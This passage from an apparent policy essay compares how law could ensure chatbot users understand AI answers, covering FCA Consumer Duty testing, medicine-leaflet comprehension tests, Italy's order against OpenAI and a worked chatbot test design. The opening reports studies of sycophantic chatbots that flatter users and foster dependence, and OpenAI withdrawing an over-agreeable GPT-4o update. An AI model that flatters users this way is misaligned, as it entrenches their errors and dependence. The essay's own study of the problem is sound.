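Reducing sycophancy is the other important change. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared flattering and non-flattering chatbots in a study of 1,604 people. Those who received flattering answers were surer that they were right in a conflict, and less willing to repair it, than those who received non-flattering answers. The choice of model therefore affected judgements that Ibrahim and colleagues had failed to change by putting banners above a flattering chatbot.

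But participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. So a provider that trains its model on users' ratings, or competes for their time, has a commercial reason to keep some flattery. It can still go too far. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

### Which of these measures does the law require?

| Measure | What existing duties cover | What remains voluntary |
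|---|---|---|
| Teaching | China: guidance for users. EU: support for the AI literacy of an organisation's own staff under Article 4 | The method and content in China; teaching customers under the EU's literacy duty |
| Uncertainty displays | EU: accuracy figures and interpretable output for deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | A confidence score or doubtful wording for each chatbot answer |
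| Source links and highlighting | No general duty in the laws compared here | Whether to show them and how well they must support the answer |
| Pauses and extra steps | China: reminders about the time spent on human-like services | Any step that makes users think before accepting an answer |
| Fewer wrong answers | China: effective measures for accuracy. Italy: DeepSeek's technical commitments | Whether a model declines when unsure |
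| Less sycophancy | China: no excessive pleasing that makes users of human-like services dependent and damages their relationships | Most flattery by general chatbots |

The legal duties only loosely match the evidence. Chinese law requires general guidance, although a short general lesson can make people reject correct answers. No law in the table requires source links, even though they reduced both kinds of error. China's 2025 standard limits refusals, which may even make models less likely to decline when they are uncertain.

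That does not yet justify making source links compulsory. The benefit in the experiment was modest and depended on good sources, and a rule requiring a link under every answer might produce many useless links. Civil liability is more flexible, because a court examining a chatbot's design can ask whether the chatbot should have consulted a source or declined to answer in that particular case.

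## Could a law require proof that users understand?

The AI rules compared so far require companies to display notices, guide users or train staff, but none requires companies to prove that users understand. Laws on financial services and medicines come closer, because they require companies to test some of their texts on real people and rewrite those that too many misunderstand.

### What UK financial firms must test

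The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied a set of rules called the Consumer Duty to financial firms since July 2023. *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, the chapter on consumer understanding, requires a firm's communications to be "likely to be understood" by its customers and to equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions.

Where appropriate, a firm must test a communication before sending it and monitor its effects afterwards. Testing is more appropriate if many people will receive the message, it prompts an important decision, or a misunderstanding could cause serious harm. A firm that finds a problem must investigate and correct it. If better wording would not be enough, the firm may have to change the product or its sales methods.

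The FCA also tells firms to "avoid unnecessary disclaimers", and it treats customers' behaviour as evidence of whether they understood. If far fewer people respond to a letter than the firm expected, this suggests they did not understand it. By that logic, a chatbot provider whose banner tells users to check the answers should find out how many of them open a source. The inference isn't certain, because a customer can understand a letter and still not respond.

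The rules set no pass mark for understanding, and the evidence of results is mixed. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) draws on a survey of 38 firms and the regulator's other supervisory work. One firm tested new product texts on vulnerable customers and redrafted them until people could recall at least 80% of the key points, a target the firm had set itself. But in many cases firms' testing was superficial, one-off or poorly documented. Several firms treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof of understanding, which the FCA does not consider reliable. The findings describe what firms do, so they don't show whether customers understand more than they did before 2023.

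The duty covers every channel, including a bank's chatbot that explains mortgages. If the chat counts as one-to-one dialogue, the bank may also have to ask customers whether they have understood, although many people say yes even if they haven't. A general chatbot falls outside the duty if its provider is not a regulated financial firm, even when a user asks it about the same mortgage.

The FCA does not plan a separate rulebook for AI. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 report, Sheldon Mills warned against rushing to write rules and called the regulator's focus on outcomes the right basis. A&O Shearman expects the Consumer Duty to stay as it is, with examples of good and poor AI practice to follow later in 2026 (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). A parliamentary committee had urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI and consumer protection by the end of the year, according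 to Freshfields (2026). Mills also recommended a public-interest AI service to help people understand financial decisions (Lewis Silkin, *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review*, 2026).

The review predicts that the duty will come under growing pressure as AI systems start to act for customers instead of only assisting them. If a customer's AI agent reads the bank's letter and switches the savings account, a test of what the customer understood may no longer reveal much about the decision.

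### Medicine leaflets and labels

Since 2005, the EU has applied a more precise test to the leaflets in medicine packs. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a leaflet must reflect the results of consultations with the patients it is for, to ensure that it is legible, clear and easy to use. The company gives the results to the authority that approves the medicine.

The European Commission's 2009 guideline on readability describes a typical test. An interviewer gives a medicine's leaflet to about 20 people, usually in two rounds of ten, and asks questions such as what to do after missing a dose. Participants have to find the answer in the leaflet and explain it in their own words. The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those who find it understand it, which means that 81% of all participants, or about 16 in 20, must do both.

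Testing 20 people can expose a confusing sentence, which the company can rewrite before the second round, but the sample is too small to prove that four in five patients understand the leaflet. If 16 of the 20 answer correctly, the true share among all patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Participants also have an interviewer waiting for an answer, while a patient at home may never read the leaflet. In 2017 the Commission reported that the language of leaflets was often still too complex and the layout not always user-friendly.

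In the United States, the required wording on a non-prescription medicine's label must be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". In 2010, the FDA described how to test this in non-binding guidance. In a label comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about imaginary patients, such as whether a man with a stomach ulcer may take the drug. The study should include people who read poorly. There is no general pass mark. The company sets a target for each message in advance, and the target should be higher where a mistake would do more harm.

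The FDA may also want to see a self-selection study, in which people decide whether the drug suits their own condition, and an actual-use study, in which they buy it and take it at home. Someone who passes the comprehension test can still fail these, for example by understanding the warning about ulcers but taking the pill anyway.

These studies can determine whether a company may sell a drug without a prescription. The American law professor Lauren Willis, in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), reports that the FDA rejected drugs when 24% of people wrongly judged themselves suitable users, accepted drugs when 5% did, and explained neither figure. Willis adds that the testing comes before approval and that companies often leave the warnings out of their advertising afterwards, so people may understand less in the shop than they did in the study.

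### The Italian campaign that never had to start

An authority can also order a company to educate the public without deciding how to measure whether people have learned from it. In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers. The campaign was to promote public understanding of how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data to train its models, and how people can object or have their data erased. It concerned privacy much more than the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

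The Garante had first ordered a campaign in April 2023, as one condition for lifting a temporary restriction on ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI responded with a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a plan for an educational video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it in advance, and doubted that the press and television plans would reach the intended audience. The later fine included €5.68 million for this failure.

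The Garante thus considered how many people the campaign would reach. For the 2024 campaign, it also wanted to approve the content and receive a report within 60 days of the campaign's end. But the order set no measure of what Italians should know by then. Surveys before and after the campaign could have measured this, for instance by asking whether people knew they could object to OpenAI's use of their data.

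OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. Ireland's data protection authority had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case instead of deciding it in November 2024. The court did not rule on OpenAI's argument that the campaign was disproportionate. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The Garante has removed the order from its website and says the removal is temporary.

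### Judging companies by what customers know

Willis would legally require companies to meet a measured level of customer understanding. Environmental law often limits the pollution from a factory's chimney and lets the company choose the filter. Under performance-based consumer law, a regulator would similarly set the share of customers who must understand a product's main costs and risks, and the company would choose how to reach that share.

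For example, a law might require that at least 80% of the customers who pay a bank's overdraft fee knew the fee existed, and how much it was, when they made the payment that triggered it. An outside auditor would question a random sample of people who had just paid the fee. The bank would pay for the audit but would not choose the auditor. If too few customers knew about the fee, the bank might have to refund some of the money. If the bank beat the target, it might wait longer for its next test.

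Under a comprehension standard, a company could no longer comply by adding small print that users don't understand. Willis describes an experiment with advertisements promising that new windows would save "up to 47%" on heating bills. About half the people who saw them believed that at least half of buyers would save about 47%. A small disclaimer that the average saving was 25% did not correct this. A comprehension standard would require the seller to drop the claim. A chatbot company that advertised expert advice above a grey warning about errors could also have to drop its claim.

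In a later article, Willis applied the idea to companies that have already broken the law. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, companies can follow detailed disclosure orders exactly and still deceive people. The commitments that Italy's competition authority accepted from DeepSeek are similarly detailed, specifying a banner's wording and position. Under Willis's approach, the authority would instead have set the share of users who must know about hallucinations and let DeepSeek decide on the banner.

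Some critics think the law cannot bring about understanding. Willis quotes two economists who wrote that "it is not possible to legislate comprehension of anything". The reply is that the law would make customers' confusion expensive for the company, which has the staff and data to reduce it, rather than command customers to understand. A company could also simplify the product so that there is less to understand.

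A more troubling objection is that companies might turn away people likely to fail the test, such as those who read poorly. Willis accepts the risk but argues that ordinary disclosure already favours well-educated customers, and that tests could focus on vulnerable ones. Companies might also hold back useful new products because people need time to learn about them. Until they do, Willis would let a company show that the product suits the people who buy it. These replies don't entirely remove either problem, and Willis concedes that regulators would face high costs.

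A compulsory test would have a clear advantage over the present position because AI providers could no longer avoid creating evidence for future claimants by leaving their warnings untested. In the United States, such a duty might also raise fewer compelled-speech problems than a duty to give a fixed warning, since each provider would choose its own words.

### A worked test for a chatbot

The overdraft test would not be enough for a chatbot, because someone can know that it makes mistakes and still accept a wrong dose. A better test would measure what people do with right and wrong answers:

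1. Independent experts choose a subject, such as medicines, and collect real chatbot answers that they have checked and found right or wrong.
2. The tester randomly assigns people to one of two interfaces. One shows the bare answer, and the other adds the feature under test, such as a warning or source links.
3. Each person sees one answer, may look things up, and decides whether to accept it.
4. The tester compares how often the two groups accept wrong answers, and how often they accept right ones.

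Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers with the bare interface, and the regulator wants to detect a fall to 50%. By the usual convention, the test should have a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. It should also have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

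The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

An interface that frightened people into rejecting every answer would easily meet this requirement, so the regulator must also require that acceptance of right answers falls by no more than a set margin. The table assumes that people accept 80% of right answers with either interface, and again uses 80% power.

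| What the test must show | People per group, judging one answer each |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers falls, if the true fall is from 60% to 50% | 385 |
| Acceptance of right answers falls by less than 10 percentage points | 252 |
| Acceptance of right answers falls by less than 5 points | 1,005 |
| Acceptance of right answers falls by less than 1 point | about 25,000 |

With a margin of 5 points, the whole test would need 2,780 people, with two groups of 385 for the wrong answers and two of 1,005 for the right ones. But an interface that lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 50% without affecting right ones would still pass both parts only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Raising the power of each part to 90% would increase this to 81%, but would require groups of 515 and 1,345.

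The margin, meaning the largest allowed fall in acceptance of correct answers, should depend on how accurate the chatbot is. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, cutting acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50% stops people from accepting one wrong answer. A 5-point fall in acceptance of correct answers would make them reject four or five correct ones. If both mistakes did equal harm, the margin would have to be about 1 point, and a test that precise would need so many participants that only a large provider could easily recruit them. A wider margin makes sense for questions about medicine doses, where accepting a wrong answer can injure someone and rejecting a correct one may only lead to a phone call to a pharmacist.

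In earlier experiments, adding source links to bare answers reduced both kinds of error, so that design would have a good chance of passing the test. The short lesson for Estonian students would probably fail, because it made them reject more right answers.

The tester should not give known wrong answers about doses to people who are looking for real medical advice. The tester would have to use volunteers and tell them the right answer afterwards, and volunteers may read more carefully than people who need the advice. The test would also not measure how people get used to a warning, unless some participants had already seen it for several weeks.

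### Difficulties and possible replies

People use the same chatbot to write poems, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. A test on medicine doses reveals little about how they judge legal answers, and nobody can test every subject. The regulator could start with a few subjects in which errors are common and harmful, such as health, law and money. Willis argues that lawmakers who require companies to disclose facts must already choose which facts matter, so a comprehension test only makes that choice visible. Testing a few subjects is enough to support a duty limited to those subjects, but not a claim that users understand the chatbot in general.

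Providers also replace their models every few months, so a result could be out of date by the time a regulator reads it. Because the test uses stored answers, it measures the interface more than the model, so the result remains useful as long as the interface and the typical errors stay the same. But a newer model may make fewer mistakes, and they may be harder to spot. The experts would have to add new errors to the test regularly, and the provider would need to test again after any major change to the interface. A provider that passed comfortably could wait longer between tests, as Willis suggests.

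Companies may learn to pass a test without serving its purpose. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes that regulators discovered this only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. A chatbot provider could likewise recognise test accounts and show them more prominent warnings. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese wants governments to examine the likely pitfalls of such standards before using them, but he does not reject the standards.

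Willis's main safeguards are randomly assigned auditors and tests on ordinary customers. Willis is less worried about companies that coach customers for the test, since a customer who memorises the overdraft fee has learned what the law was meant to teach. Coaching is a bigger problem with chatbots, because a user who memorises which of 200 stored answers are wrong is no better prepared to judge the chatbot's next answer. The auditors would therefore have to keep the stored answers secret and replace them often.

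EU lawmakers also gave the cost to small firms as one reason for weakening the AI literacy duty. Paying 2,780 participants $3 each would cost about $8,300, and hiring experts to check the answers could cost more. Willis would exempt small firms or have the regulator pay, and cites a proposal by two other law professors to cover only sellers with more than 500 employees or $20 million in annual retail sales. The FCA instead accepts smaller tests. Every fortnight, one small firm tried out its arrears letters and renewal page on three to five customers, who had to read back the key points. That is too few people to show a fall from 60% to 50%, but they can reveal that a sentence makes no sense. A small company that builds on a larger firm's model could also use an interface that the larger firm has already tested.

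Many users do not want to learn about AI. Willis agrees that people do not want to understand everything they buy, and for such cases proposes suitability standards, which measure whether a product works out well for its users. A regulator could apply this to a chatbot by testing the whole service. People would ask the current model realistic questions, and an auditor would count how many ended up with the right tax deadline or dose. The provider could then improve its score by having the model quote an official source or decline to answer when its confidence is low, even if users had learned nothing. But the test would have to be repeated for each new model.
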